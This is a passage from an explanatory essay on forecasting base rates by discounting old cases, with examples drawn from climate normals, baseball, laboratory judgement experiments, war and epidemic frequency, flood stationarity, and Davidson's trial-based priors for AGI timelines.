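The bound on the total shortfall does not grow with the number of forecasts, so the average shortfall per forecast shrinks as the record lengthens. *CRPS Learning* (Berrisch and Ziel, 2021) gives log(K)/t as the best possible rate for matching the best of K candidate forecasters after t forecasts. The shortfall against the best fixed mixture of candidates shrinks more slowly, in proportion to √(log(K)/t). Both guarantees are relative to the candidates, so they do not help if every candidate discounts too slowly.

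Dynamic model averaging allows the best discount rate to change over time. Between outcomes, it moves the candidates' weights closer together, for instance by raising each to the power 0.99 and rescaling. A λ that forecast badly long ago can then regain weight quickly if conditions become more turbulent. However, the method requires a second forgetting factor, which is even harder to determine from the record than the first.

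#### The long tail of a mixture

Averaging over discount rates keeps very old cases relevant for longer than a single discount rate would. Suppose a forecaster with a long record averages the forecasts from λ = 0.90 and λ = 0.99. The newest case gets 10% of the weight in the first forecast and 1% in the second, so 5.5% overall. A single λ of 0.945 gives the newest case the same weight. The table compares the average with this single rate.

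| Age of case | Mixture of 0.90 and 0.99 | Single λ = 0.945 |
|---|---|---|
| New | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 10 years | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 50 years | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 100 years | 0.18% | 0.02% |

The mixture discounts faster at first, mainly because of the λ = 0.90 component, and much more slowly later. By age 50, that component gives a case almost no weight. Nearly all of the remaining weight comes from λ = 0.99, which removes only 1% a year. A century-old case gets almost ten times as much weight as under the single discount factor. If the candidates cover all discount rates down to zero evenly, the weight of a very old case is roughly proportional to one over the square of its age, a slower decline than any exponential.

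Slow discount rates in the mixture keep some weight on old cases, because the base rate may have hardly changed and the old data may still be good evidence. A forecaster who is sure that the world has changed a great deal should leave the slow rates out.

### Two tests with many records

Weather stations and sports leagues provide many parallel records, which makes it possible to measure how much history is useful.

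#### Climate normals

Meteorologists usually define the normal temperature for a place and season as the average over 30 years. In *Long-Lead Seasonal Temperature Prediction Using Optimal Climate Normals*, Huang and colleagues (1996) tested how many recent years to average to best predict the same season in the following year. They used temperatures from 344 divisions of the United States between 1931 and 1993. The best number of years varied from place to place. For a single number to use across the whole country, they recommended 10 years for temperature and 15 for precipitation, both much shorter than the standard 30.

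By Hirano and Wright's formulas, if the underlying level follows a random walk, the best window is √3/δ periods, where δ is the typical drift per period divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For yearly temperatures, a ten-year window is best if δ is about 17%, and a 30-year window is best if it is about 6%. At 17%, the matching half-life for exponential discounting is only four years.

The 344 divisions are not independent tests, since a warm winter usually affects many neighbouring divisions at once, but they still provide far more evidence about the speed of change than one thermometer would. Peng, Kumar and van den Dool report in *An analysis of OCN and EOCN methods of climate forecast of CPC* that the US Climate Prediction Center chose the ten-year average for its operational forecasts using data from before 1994. That window may not suit a climate that warms at a different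 speed than it did in those decades.

The same agency developed a variant that uses different averaging periods for different large-scale temperature patterns, because some patterns change more slowly than others. This improved the forecasts, which suggests that a single discount rate for a whole dataset can be too crude even when there is plenty of data.

#### Baseball teams

Mahler first checked that the underlying strength of his 16 baseball teams had changed. He divided each team's 60-year record into 12 five-year blocks and tested whether all 12 could have had the same average. For every team, if the average had stayed the same, the chance of seeing differences between blocks as large as those observed was below 0.2%.

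As described earlier, the best exponential weights put about 55% on the latest season, but the score changes little around that value. Mahler tried weights from 0% to 100% in both leagues, and also ran the seasons backwards, using later ones to "predict" earlier ones, to see how much the answer depended on the particular sequence. The best weights for the two leagues were 53% and 60% going forwards, and 58% and 54% going backwards. For any weight between 40% and 70%, the typical error across the four tests was about 7.5 percentage points. That range covers half-lives from 0.6 to 1.4 seasons, so decades of data on 16 teams determine the half-life only to within about a factor of two. However, an error of that size in the half-life adds almost nothing to the prediction error.

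Going further outside the range, to 10% on the latest season, raised the typical error to 8.4 points. Even with equal weights, combining five seasons with the league average gave a typical error of 7.7 points, compared with 7.2 when only one season was used.

Mahler's recommended forecast of a team's losses gives 55% of the weight to the latest season, 10% to each of the two before it and 25% to the league average. It missed by about ten losses, but much of that error is luck, since chance alone moves a team's result by about six losses in a season of 150 games. Mahler prefers this formula to slightly more accurate ones that use more years because it is simpler.

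The best discount rate can depend more on the choice of score than on the data. Insurers also want their errors to be unrelated to their forecasts, so that clients with high premiums are as good business as those with low ones. By that standard alone, the best exponential weight on the latest season was between 5% and 10%, a half-life of roughly seven to 14 seasons instead of less than one. Mahler points out that this standard does not penalise large errors as long as they show no pattern, and warns against relying on any single criterion. Someone who wants accurate probabilities should use the log score or squared error, and score forecasts at the horizon they care about.

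### How people discount by eye

Many forecasters look at a record and adjust their estimate for how much things seem to have changed, without ever choosing a λ. Experimenters can compare such judgments with the best possible forecast in the laboratory, where they know how fast the underlying process changes.

In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005), participants watched a computer draw red and blue balls. The draws started from an urn with mostly red balls and could switch permanently to one with mostly blue balls. The chance of a switch before each draw ranged from about 2% to 20%. The urns' contents also varied, from 60% red in the first urn and 40% in the second to 90% and 10%, which made the draws more informative. The screen displayed these numbers throughout, so participants had all the information they needed to calculate the right answer.

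In one experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct guess. They should have predicted blue as soon as a switch was more likely than not. In the condition with the rarest switches and least informative urns, they first predicted blue when the true probability of a switch was only 11% on average. With the most frequent switches and most informative urns, they waited until it was 90%. Across all conditions, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have.

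Massey and Wu argue that people react to the latest signals and give too little thought to the system that produces them, a tendency they call system neglect. A run of blue balls looks much the same whether switches are common or rare, so people respond to it similarly. This leads to relative overreaction in stable, noisy settings and relative underreaction in unstable ones with clear signals.

How strongly people react overall depends on the task. In another experiment, 40 participants stated the probability of a switch after each ball and reacted too weakly in 11 of the 12 conditions. Massey and Wu suggest that people asked for probabilities adjust too little from their previous answer, whereas a prediction of red or blue does not allow small adjustments. Even so, underreaction was greatest where switches were most frequent and signals clearest.

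A third experiment tested whether random error could explain the pattern. Answers near 0% or 100% can be wrong in only one direction, which might look like a bias, so Massey and Wu matched sequences across conditions to keep the correct final probability near 40%, 50% or 60%. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones in a stable, noisy condition pointed to a switch about as strongly as red, red, blue, red, blue, red in an unstable, informative one. Participants still overestimated the probability in the stable condition and underestimated it in the unstable one. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* reports the same pattern in 30 people whose brain activity the researchers recorded.

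Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, studied a task closer to estimating a drifting rate. Participants forecast the next value of a series whose underlying level followed a random walk plus noise. The best forecast moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each new value, and the paper's formula for that fraction is

2/(1 + √(1 + 4/δ²))

With a discount factor of λ, the estimate moves a fraction 1 − λ of the way toward each new value, which is the constant gain K of the Kalman filter. When the level never changed, the correct fraction was zero, but study participants moved 39% of the way. When the typical step in the level was four times the noise, the correct fraction was 94%, but they moved only 70%.

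Katok and Hyndman (2023) replicated the finding in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*. They repeated these two conditions online with 135 students in Texas, while a partner team tested 139 in Michigan. In the stable condition the fractions were 37% in Texas and 29% in Michigan, and in the unstable condition they were 79% at both universities. All were somewhat closer to the correct values than in the original study, but still clearly wrong in the same direction.

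Kremer and colleagues found that these biases reduced accuracy more in stable settings than in unstable ones. This matters because base rates are usually fairly stable. For the flooded road with λ = 0.95, each new year should move the estimate only 5% of the way toward the latest outcome. Someone who reacted as strongly as the participants in the stable condition would be using a half-life of about 1.4 years.

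Insurance purchases suggest something similar outside the laboratory. Gallagher (2014) found that the number of US households with flood insurance jumps in the year after a flood and then declines steadily to its earlier level. A model of learning in which people forget old floods, or never knew about them, fitted this behaviour best. Fast discounting can result from not knowing about older cases, as well as from believing that the risk has changed.

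### Setting a half-life by judgement

When the record is too short to determine λ, the following steps turn a judgement about drift into a forecast.

1. **Deal with known changes first.** A study note by the Society of Actuaries (2014) says that trends, abrupt changes at specific dates and economic cycles call for adjustments to the data before any weighting by age. Discounting is for the drift that remains.
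2. **State the expected drift.** Judge how far the rate typically moves over ten years, and divide by √10 to get the yearly step. The square root applies because steps in a random walk partly cancel out. For the flooded road, suppose an engineer expects a change of about six percentage points in ten years, or two points a year.
3. **Convert the drift to a half-life.** The earlier rule of thumb, 0.69/δ, gives 16 years for a flood rate near 30% that moves by two points a year.
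4. **Compare it with the record and with similar records.** A different half-life deserves preference if its total log score is better by two or more. Smaller leads are mostly luck.
5. **Calculate the forecast at half and double the half-life.** These correspond to twice and half the expected drift.

For the dated flood record, with Laplace's prior at full weight, the last step gives these forecasts for year 61.

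| Assumed drift | Half-life | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points a year | 8 years | 37% |
| 2 points a year | 16 years | 32% |
| 1 point a year | 32 years | 28% |

The highest and lowest forecasts differ by nine points, about one standard deviation of the beta distribution around the middle forecast. Uncertainty about the half-life therefore adds to the uncertainty from having few floods but does not dominate it.

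Whether the half-life needs more thought depends on the decision. If the highway department would raise the road whenever the yearly chance of a flood exceeds 25%, it would raise the road under all three forecasts. With a threshold of 35%, the choice depends on the forecast, and the department would learn more from the records of other roads than from further analysis of this one.

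## Rare events, where old cases are most of the evidence

Major wars, disastrous floods and pandemics are so rare that a forecaster who looks only at recent decades may find no cases. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, and that rate typically changes by a tenth of its value in a year, for example from 2% to 2.2% or 1.8%. The drift-to-noise ratio δ is then 0.0143, and the earlier rule of thumb gives a half-life of 48 years.

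On average, one event happens every 48 years, and a 48-year period has a 38% chance of containing none. The rate typically doubles or halves in that time. A case from 48 years ago therefore dates from when the rate was quite different, but it still deserves half the weight of a new one because recent decades contain so little evidence. Even with the best half-life, the typical error is about 1.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate.

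With a shorter half-life, the estimate depends mostly on how long ago the last event happened. The table assumes no prior and a long record in which events come exactly 50 years apart.

| Half-life | Events expected in one half-life | Estimate just after an event | Estimate just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.2 | 6.9% | 0.23% |
| 25 years | 0.5 | 3.6% | 0.94% |
| 48 years | 1 | 2.8% | 1.4% |
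| 100 years | 2 | 2.4% | 1.7% |

With a ten-year half-life, the estimate rises thirtyfold in one year and then falls for half a century, although the true rate never changes. Adding a prior of one imaginary event in 50 imaginary years makes the estimate steadier. It then rises to 3.1% after each event and falls back to 1.6%, just above the 1.5% floor set by the prior. But the prior now supplies 77% of the total weight, compared with 42% under the 48-year half-life, so the forecast depends mainly on the forecaster's choice of prior.

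### Have large wars become rarer?

Scholars have long debated whether the "long peace" since the Second World War reflects a lower rate of large wars or good luck. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller counted about two systemic wars per century over the past five centuries, or 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of going 81 years without one, as the world did from 1945 to 2026, is 19%. The chance falls to 5% after about 150 years, which is how long Braumoeller thinks the peace would have to last to establish a trend.

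In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset reached a similar conclusion with an analysis he first published in 2018. He used the Correlates of War list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had proposed in the mid-20th century that wars begin at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law, under which huge wars are rare but not negligible. In Clauset's fit, which covers wars with more than about 7,000 deaths, a war ten times as deadly is only 3.4 times as rare. Long runs of smaller wars are therefore normal, even if the rate of wars and the distribution of their sizes stay the same.

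Clauset defined large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. The rate halved, but 24 wars are fewer than the 36 events needed to establish a doubling or halving. If the rate had been constant and the 1940 cut was chosen in advance, five or fewer of the 24 wars would fall in the later period about 10% of the time.

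The long peace attracted attention because it was quiet, so nobody had chosen the period in advance. Clauset therefore simulated alternative histories, keeping the dates of all 95 wars and drawing each war's size at random from the historical sizes. In 62% of these histories, at least one stretch of 64 years had five or fewer large wars. He then extended the post-war pace of one large war every 12.8 years into the future. That pace would have to hold for another 100 years to become statistically distinguishable from an unchanged risk, and having no large wars at all after 2003 would shorten the wait by only a few decades. Clauset concludes that any change cannot have been dramatic, but he does not rule out a smaller one.

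The review *Forecasting* (2020) cites a similar argument by Cirillo and Taleb that a few peaceful decades are statistically meaningless because major conflicts are so far apart. It also quotes a 19th-century writer who, just after a peace of nearly forty years had ended, thought war was becoming rarer.

#### Replies that find a change

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, examined the same 95 wars but used the number killed in each instead of counting only the large wars, which gets more information from a short list. They found that the distribution of battle deaths had changed. Their best estimate of the date is 1950, when the Korean War began, although *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) notes that 1939 and 1965 are also likely candidates. Hjort told the magazine Apollon that the difference between the earlier and later wars is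 clear even though the date is not.

In an earlier version of the argument, published with the University of Oslo, Hjort found that the median war that began before 1945 killed 11,808 people in battle, compared with 5,330 for later wars. Among the 51 deadliest wars, the contrast between earlier and later wars was sharpest when he divided them at 1965, with a p-value of 0.007. Because he chose that date by searching for the sharpest contrast, the p-value overstates the evidence for a change. A general test for a change at any date did not reject a constant distribution, and a version tuned to detect breaks gave a p-value of 0.06.

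Two papers from 2026 also favour a change but add little independent evidence. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* supplements the battle deaths with the frequency of the word "anti-war" in books after 1914. The word counts alone put the change at 1962, and the combined data put it at 1965. Adding the word counts is informative only if the same shift in attitudes lay behind both series, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption. *Pi-Change* covers a wider set of conflicts from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars, and its results support the long peace. However, its method favours breaks near dates that the user supplies, and the dates used here, 1914 and 1939, come from the same history that the data record.

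#### Which wars to count

Braumoeller disputes the measures as well as the statistics. World population grew about sevenfold between 1800 and 2010, so battle deaths per person would have fallen even if wars had stayed as frequent and as deadly. He prefers to divide the number of times states use force against each other by the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight. The Mershon Center reports that this measure showed essentially no change over 200 years.

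In his book *Only the Dead*, the median rate at which conflicts began quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). He found no significant change in how deadly wars were. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that only one of his three measures showed a decline, and only at the end of the Cold War.

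The psychologist Steven Pinker popularised the idea that war is declining with his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. In National Geographic's *Study challenges theory modern nations are less warlike*, he objected that counting every use of force mixes skirmishes with major wars. In a review of Braumoeller's *Only the Dead*, Spagat accepted that conflicts have not become steadily less frequent. But he called the case for unchanged war sizes weak, because Braumoeller had failed to find a difference between the slopes of two power laws and then treated the distributions as identical.

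The old records are also incomplete. The Correlates of War list includes 19th-century wars only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so it has none in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, uses a newer dataset called Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and does not have this requirement. Wars began about half as often in the 19th century as after 1950 in the older list, but nearly twice as often in Project Mars. The Project Mars rate was 1.34 wars a year up to 1950 and 0.80 a year afterwards, a drop that would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

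This evidence disappears for the largest wars. Project Mars lists ten wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths in the 151 years up to 1950 and four in the next 61 years, a rate of 6.6% a year in both periods. Spagat and colleagues calculate that even for wars above the median size, their test would miss a 30% decline more than half the time. For the deadliest quarter of wars, they expect the decline to become statistically significant if fewer than four begin between 2012 and 2031. Five began in the previous 20 years, and the war in Ukraine already counts towards the total for 2012 to 2031. Their date for reaching significance is about 70 years earlier than Clauset's because they use a fuller record and a different test.

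A forecaster can make an estimate before either date. By Clauset's counts, the rate from the full record implies a 73% chance that at least one large war will begin within ten years, while the rate since 1940 implies 54%. Averaging the two rates gives about 65%. Learning whether the rate fell would therefore move the forecast by about ten points in either direction.

### Separate discounts for frequency and severity

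The rate of extreme events equals the rate of all events multiplied by the share that become extreme. Braumoeller's most alarming forecast combines the two. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports it as a 13% chance that at least one war in the next hundred years will kill more than 1% of humanity in battle, assuming 50 wars per century and that their sizes keep following the same power law. Spagat objects that the forecast extends the power law far beyond any war on record.

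Frequency and severity may need different discounts. Every event, large or small, is evidence about frequency, so a few decades of data can be enough to estimate it. Only a handful of cases per century are evidence about the extreme end of the severity distribution, so estimating that requires a much longer record. Frequency and severity can also change for unrelated reasons. For example, farming practices may affect how often a new disease reaches people, while medical care affects how many of them it kills.

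Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, applied this approach to four centuries of epidemics. They measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by world population, and estimated the distribution of intensities from 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They left out later ones because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end. The same distribution fitted the whole period. In its tail, an epidemic ten times as intense is about five times as rare. Marani and colleagues therefore kept the intensity distribution fixed, without discounting older epidemics, and let the frequency of epidemics change from one 20-year window to the next.

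The Spanish flu killed about 5.7 people per thousand per year from 1918 to 1920. The table gives three estimates of how often an epidemic at least that intense would occur.

| Frequency estimated from | Average time between such epidemics | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| The 20-year window around 1918 | 91 years | 1.1% |
| A constant rate over the whole record | 235 years | 0.4% |
| The 2000–2019 window | 400 years | 0.25% |

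A 20-year window works here because the frequency is estimated from smaller epidemics too. Counting only Spanish-flu-sized epidemics would be useless, since almost every window would contain none. Under the fitted distribution, about one epidemic in 285 is as intense as the Spanish flu, so a recurrence time of 400 years corresponds to about 14 epidemics of all sizes between 2000 and 2019.

Fourteen epidemics is still a small sample. The published 95% range of 332 to 489 years accounts for errors in the historical death tolls but not for chance variation in the number of epidemics. Given that variation, the recurrence time could be anywhere from about 240 to 750 years, a range that effectively includes the constant-rate estimate. A longer window would reduce this error but would include decades when epidemics were more common.

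Keeping severity fixed is also a substantive assumption. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 has a recurrence time of 59 years. They suggest that the death toll might have been eight times higher without lockdowns and other measures, and they estimate a recurrence time of 209 years for an epidemic of that intensity. A severity distribution from before 1945 describes how deadly epidemics were when medicine could do little about them. A forecaster would have to adjust it to estimate the expected number of deaths today.

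The same method gives a lower figure for very large wars than a direct count does. In Project Mars, 14 of the 252 wars had more than 100,000 battle deaths, or 5.6%. Multiplying this share by the post-1950 rate of 0.80 wars a year gives 4.5% a year, whereas counting the four very large wars since 1950 gives 6.6%. The lower figure is right if wars of all sizes became rarer in the same proportion, but too low if mainly small wars did. The median war in Project Mars was deadlier after 1950 than before, which suggests the share of large wars may have risen, but four cases are too few to confirm it.

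### When better records look like a rising rate

Old epidemics are easy to miss. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* collects 5,338 records of epidemics from 2,500 years of Chinese history. Only 247 date from before the Ming dynasty, which began in 1368, while 1,898 come from the Ming and 3,193 from the Qing dynasty that followed. That is about one record every eight years before 1368 and about seven a year under the Ming. According to the study, better documentation may explain part of the increase.

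Spillovers, in which an infection passes from an animal to a person, have the same problem. Many cause a few cases of fever in a remote village and then die out, so the number on record depends on who is looking and whether a laboratory can identify the virus. Suppose every decade has 100 small outbreaks and five large ones. Observers always notice the large ones, but the share of small ones they detect rises from 10% to 40%.

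| | Early decade | Late decade |
|---|---|---|
| Small outbreaks recorded | 10 | 40 |
| Large outbreaks recorded | 5 | 5 |
| Total recorded | 15 | 45 |
| Share that are large | 33% | 11% |

The recorded rate triples while the true rate stays the same. Exponential forgetting would follow the increase, which is appropriate for predicting how many outbreaks observers will record next decade, but not how many will happen. Anyone who estimated the speed of drift from these totals would get a figure that is far too high and choose too short a half-life.

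Estimating frequency and severity separately can make the error worse. A forecaster who took the share of large outbreaks from the early decade and the frequency of outbreaks from the late one would predict 15 large outbreaks per decade, three times the true number. Marani and colleagues acknowledge that changes in monitoring affect their record, but argue that they mostly affect the earliest part and not the recent estimates. But those estimates combine recent counts with a severity distribution from 1600 to 1945. If modern surveillance detects twice as many small epidemics as the older sources did, the comparable count for 2000–2019 is about seven instead of 14, and the recurrence time for a Spanish flu is about 800 years.

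Marani and colleagues also calculate that if the rate of disease emergence tripled, the recurrence time would fall from 400 years to 127. They cite research that found a large increase in that rate between 1940 and 2000. The weight this shorter estimate deserves depends on how much of the reported increase came from new diseases rather than better detection.

Severity can help tell the two apart. If the total rises but the number of large events stays flat, as in the table, better detection is a likely explanation. Counting only events that any observer would have noticed removes most of the bias, though it leaves fewer cases. This method does not help when the old records also omit large events, as the Correlates of War list does with many colonial wars.

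### Floods, and changes with a known cause

Hydrologists have had a similar dispute about stationarity, the assumption that the probability of a flood of a given size does not change over time. In a 2008 paper in *Science*, Milly and colleagues declared stationarity dead because human-caused climate change was altering rainfall and river flows beyond their historical range. Engineers still rely on the assumption. The UK government's *Rapid evidence assessment of non stationarity in sources of UK flooding* reports that British estimates of extreme rainfall, river flows, waves and storm surges all use it, and warns that flood defences may be inadequate if the assumption is wrong.

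The hydrologists Koutsoyiannis and Montanari reply in *Risks from dismissing stationarity* that observations have not confirmed the climate models' earlier projections for rivers and rainfall. They accept that many river records contain trends, but argue that longer records show such trends are common everywhere and do not continue in one direction.

Serinaldi and Kilsby argue in *Stationarity is undead* (2015) that the extra sampling error from fitting a trend can outweigh the benefit. For example, suppose a river's highest level each year is normally distributed around an average, with a known standard deviation of one metre, and the record covers 30 years. The average of those 30 levels has a typical sampling error of 0.18 metres. A straight line fitted to the same data and extended 20 years beyond the record has a typical error of 0.75 metres.

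For rare floods, this difference is large. An engineer who wants an embankment that the river will overtop in only 1% of years should build it 2.33 metres above the true average level. The table shows the actual chance of overtopping if the average level never changed but the engineer's estimate of it is wrong by the typical amount.

| Method | Estimate too high | Estimate too low |
|---|---|---|
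| Average of 30 years | 0.6% a year | 1.6% a year |
| Trend extended 20 years | 0.1% a year | 5.7% a year |

Ignoring a real trend is just as dangerous, though. If the average level were rising by 2.1 centimetres a year, the plain average would be about 0.73 metres too low by the end of the 20 years, and the two methods would have the same typical error. A faster rise would favour the trend line. But 2.1 centimetres a year is also the standard error of the slope in a 30-year record, so the data can't reliably show whether fitting a trend would help or do harm.

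Serinaldi and Kilsby conclude that when the form of the change or its physical causes are uncertain, engineers should keep stationary models and allow generously for uncertainty, including the tendency of wet years to cluster. Their argument is weaker when the cause is well understood. British engineers, for example, do not routinely treat average sea level as stationary. Scientists can predict from physics that warming oceans and melting ice will raise it, and tide gauges measure it continuously, so nobody has to infer the trend from a few extreme storms.

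A known physical cause can justify discounting older cases when the counts alone cannot. If the flood rate has risen from 2% to 4% a year, establishing the doubling from counts would take 36 floods in total, which means 600 years of records before the change and 600 years after it. A hydraulic model of the river can estimate the change immediately from measurements of rainfall, land and water flow.

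The cause also indicates how to discount. Suppose a river overtopped its embankment twice in 100 years, both times in the first 80. Twenty years ago, developers paved much of the land upstream, and engineers calculate that this doubled the yearly chance of overtopping. Using only the years since then gives two bad options, an estimate of 0% or one that comes entirely from the prior. Using the full record equally gives 2%. The better method is to count each of the first 80 years as half a year of exposure to today's risk, while keeping both floods:

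2 / (80 × 0.5 + 20) = 3.3% a year

If the engineers think the chance might have risen by a factor of 1.5 to 3, the estimate ranges from 2.7% to 4.3%. The old cases are still most of the evidence, but the forecaster has adjusted them to present conditions.

For war, the proposed causes are harder to quantify. Spagat and colleagues argue that the Korean War taught American and Soviet leaders to keep their conflicts limited, and they credit the end of colonial rule and UN peacekeeping with reducing violence later. Clauset points out other forces, such as nationalism and weakening alliances, that can raise the risk again. These effects have no agreed size, so forecasters cannot yet correct for them as they can for the paved river. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset said that a model of who fought, where and why might somewhat shorten the 100 to 140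 years needed to establish a change.

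## Counting trials by effort or computing power instead of years

In the river example, where developers had paved land upstream, the best use of the old record was to count each early year as half a year of exposure to today's risk. Similarly, when an event becomes more frequent because people make more attempts, a forecaster can count the attempts, or trials, instead of discounting the old years.

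### Rates per trial

Suppose a drug company has tested compounds for 60 years with these results.

| Period | Compounds tested | New drugs | Drugs per year | Drugs per 1,000 compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 40 years | 2,000 | 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Last 20 years | 10,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |

New drugs became ten times as frequent, but only because the company tested ten times as many compounds a year. The forecast therefore has two parts:

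rate per trial = total events / total trials

expected events next year = rate per trial × trials next year

If the company plans to test 800 compounds next year, it should expect 0.8 new drugs, which means a 55% chance of at least one. Yearly averages give lower figures: 0.2 drugs from the full record, 0.35 from exponential forgetting with λ = 0.95, and 0.5 from the last 20 years. Even the 20-year average is too low because it doesn't account for the planned increase in testing.

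Every compound counts equally here, however long ago the company tested it. The first 40 years still have little influence, because they contain only a sixth of the compounds. If the number of trials grows by a steady proportion g each year, each year has 1/(1 + g) times the weight of the year after it. These are the same weights as in exponential forgetting with λ = 1/(1 + g), though here they come from a count of trials rather than a judgement about drift. For example, growth of 11% a year corresponds to λ = 0.90 and a half-life of 6.6 years.

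The method assumes that the rate per trial is constant. If chemists test the most promising compounds first, the rate per compound will fall over time, and older trials will still need discounting. Twelve drugs are too few to check whether the rate is constant, since detecting even a doubling takes about 36 events.

### Davidson's forecast for AGI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses trials to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI research each year and that nobody has built AGI, then asks what that person should believe.

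The simplest answer treats each year as a trial and applies Laplace's rule. Researchers usually date the field of AI to a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years. The rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021, 1/67 in 2022 if 2021 fails, and so on. The chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

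which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson considers this too high. Laplace's rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The second figure also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial, and rises to 99% if each trial is a month. Davidson therefore replaces the rule with a more general one that has four inputs:

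- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, before anyone has failed.
- The number of virtual successes determines how slowly failures reduce that chance. They are the imaginary successes in the prior.
- The regime start-time is the date from which failures count.
- The trial definition states what a trial is, such as a calendar year or a given increase in computing power.

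If the first-trial probability is 1/N, there are v virtual successes and n trials have failed, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case with N = 2 and v = 1. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of success on the next trial falls to 1/200 after 100 failures. It would fall only to 1/110 with ten virtual successes, and to 1/1,100 with a tenth of a virtual success. Davidson finds the last two updates unreasonable and uses one virtual success for most calculations.

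For the central estimate, the first-trial probability is 1/300. The chance of success in 2021 is then 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364, and the chance that all 16 years fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

The forecast for 2036 is therefore 4.2%. With one virtual success, the same cancellation gives a general formula for the chance of success within the next k trials:

k/(N + n + k − 1)

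#### Where the 1/300 comes from

A record without successes is weak evidence of how high the chance of success was to begin with, so Davidson looks at other kinds of achievement. One reference class is ambitious technologies that a scientific field was explicitly trying to build. Davidson lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failed projects, so Davidson conservatively assumes a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300 a year.

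Mathematicians have solved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1/170 a year, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. Technologies that transformed work and society suggest an upper limit of about 1/130, if there have been only two. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and considers anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable, which gives forecasts from 1.5% to 8.9%.

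Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated explainer, points out that the framework depends very heavily on this subjective choice of reference classes. The explainer mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the forecast for 2036. The correct figure is a third of 1%.

### Researchers and computing power

A calendar year counts the same whether ten people or 100,000 are working on a problem. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. If that total grows at a constant percentage rate, each year has the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

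The conversion starts from US research as a whole, in which the effective number of researchers grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson assumes that the 1/300 applies to a field growing at this typical speed. Published papers suggested that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, which produces 2.5 times as many 1% increases. The 64 years up to 2020 then contain as many trials as 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years up to 2036 as many as 40. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

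40/(300 + 159 + 39) = 8%

The faster growth adds failures as well as opportunities, so 2.5 times as many trials only doubles the forecast.

The third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. To compare computing power with research, Davidson uses OpenAI's finding that, over seven years, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given performance on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings. The total number of researcher-years roughly doubled in that time. Davidson's central assumption is that five doublings of computing power are worth one doubling of research, so each doubling of computing power counts as about 3.3 ordinary years.

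The count runs from the computing power one dollar could buy in 1956 to the amount used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at a cost of about $4.6 million. Davidson then assumes that by 2036 the price of computing power will fall a hundredfold and the most expensive training run will cost either $100 million or $100 billion.

| Trial | Ordinary years of failure by 2020 | Ordinary years of trials, 2021–2036 | Forecast for 2036 |
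|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 159 | 40 | 8% |
| 1% more computing power, $100 million | 193 | 37 | 7% |
| 1% more computing power, $100 billion | 193 | 69 | 12% |

The two forecasts for computing power average about 10%. Davidson's central figure is 15% because it also includes three calculations based on biology. One assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as many operations as a human brain performs in 30 years, about 10²⁴. The other two use an estimate for the whole of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations, and start counting failures only at 10²¹. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³, so these two calculations leave out most of the failures before 2020. That accounts for most of the increase from 10% to 15%.

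Davidson's overall estimate is 8%. Davidson initially gives 30% weight to each trial definition and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then reduces the weight of any model that made AGI likely by 2020. Other inputs that Davidson finds plausible give results from 1% to 18%.

### The start date as a cut-off on history

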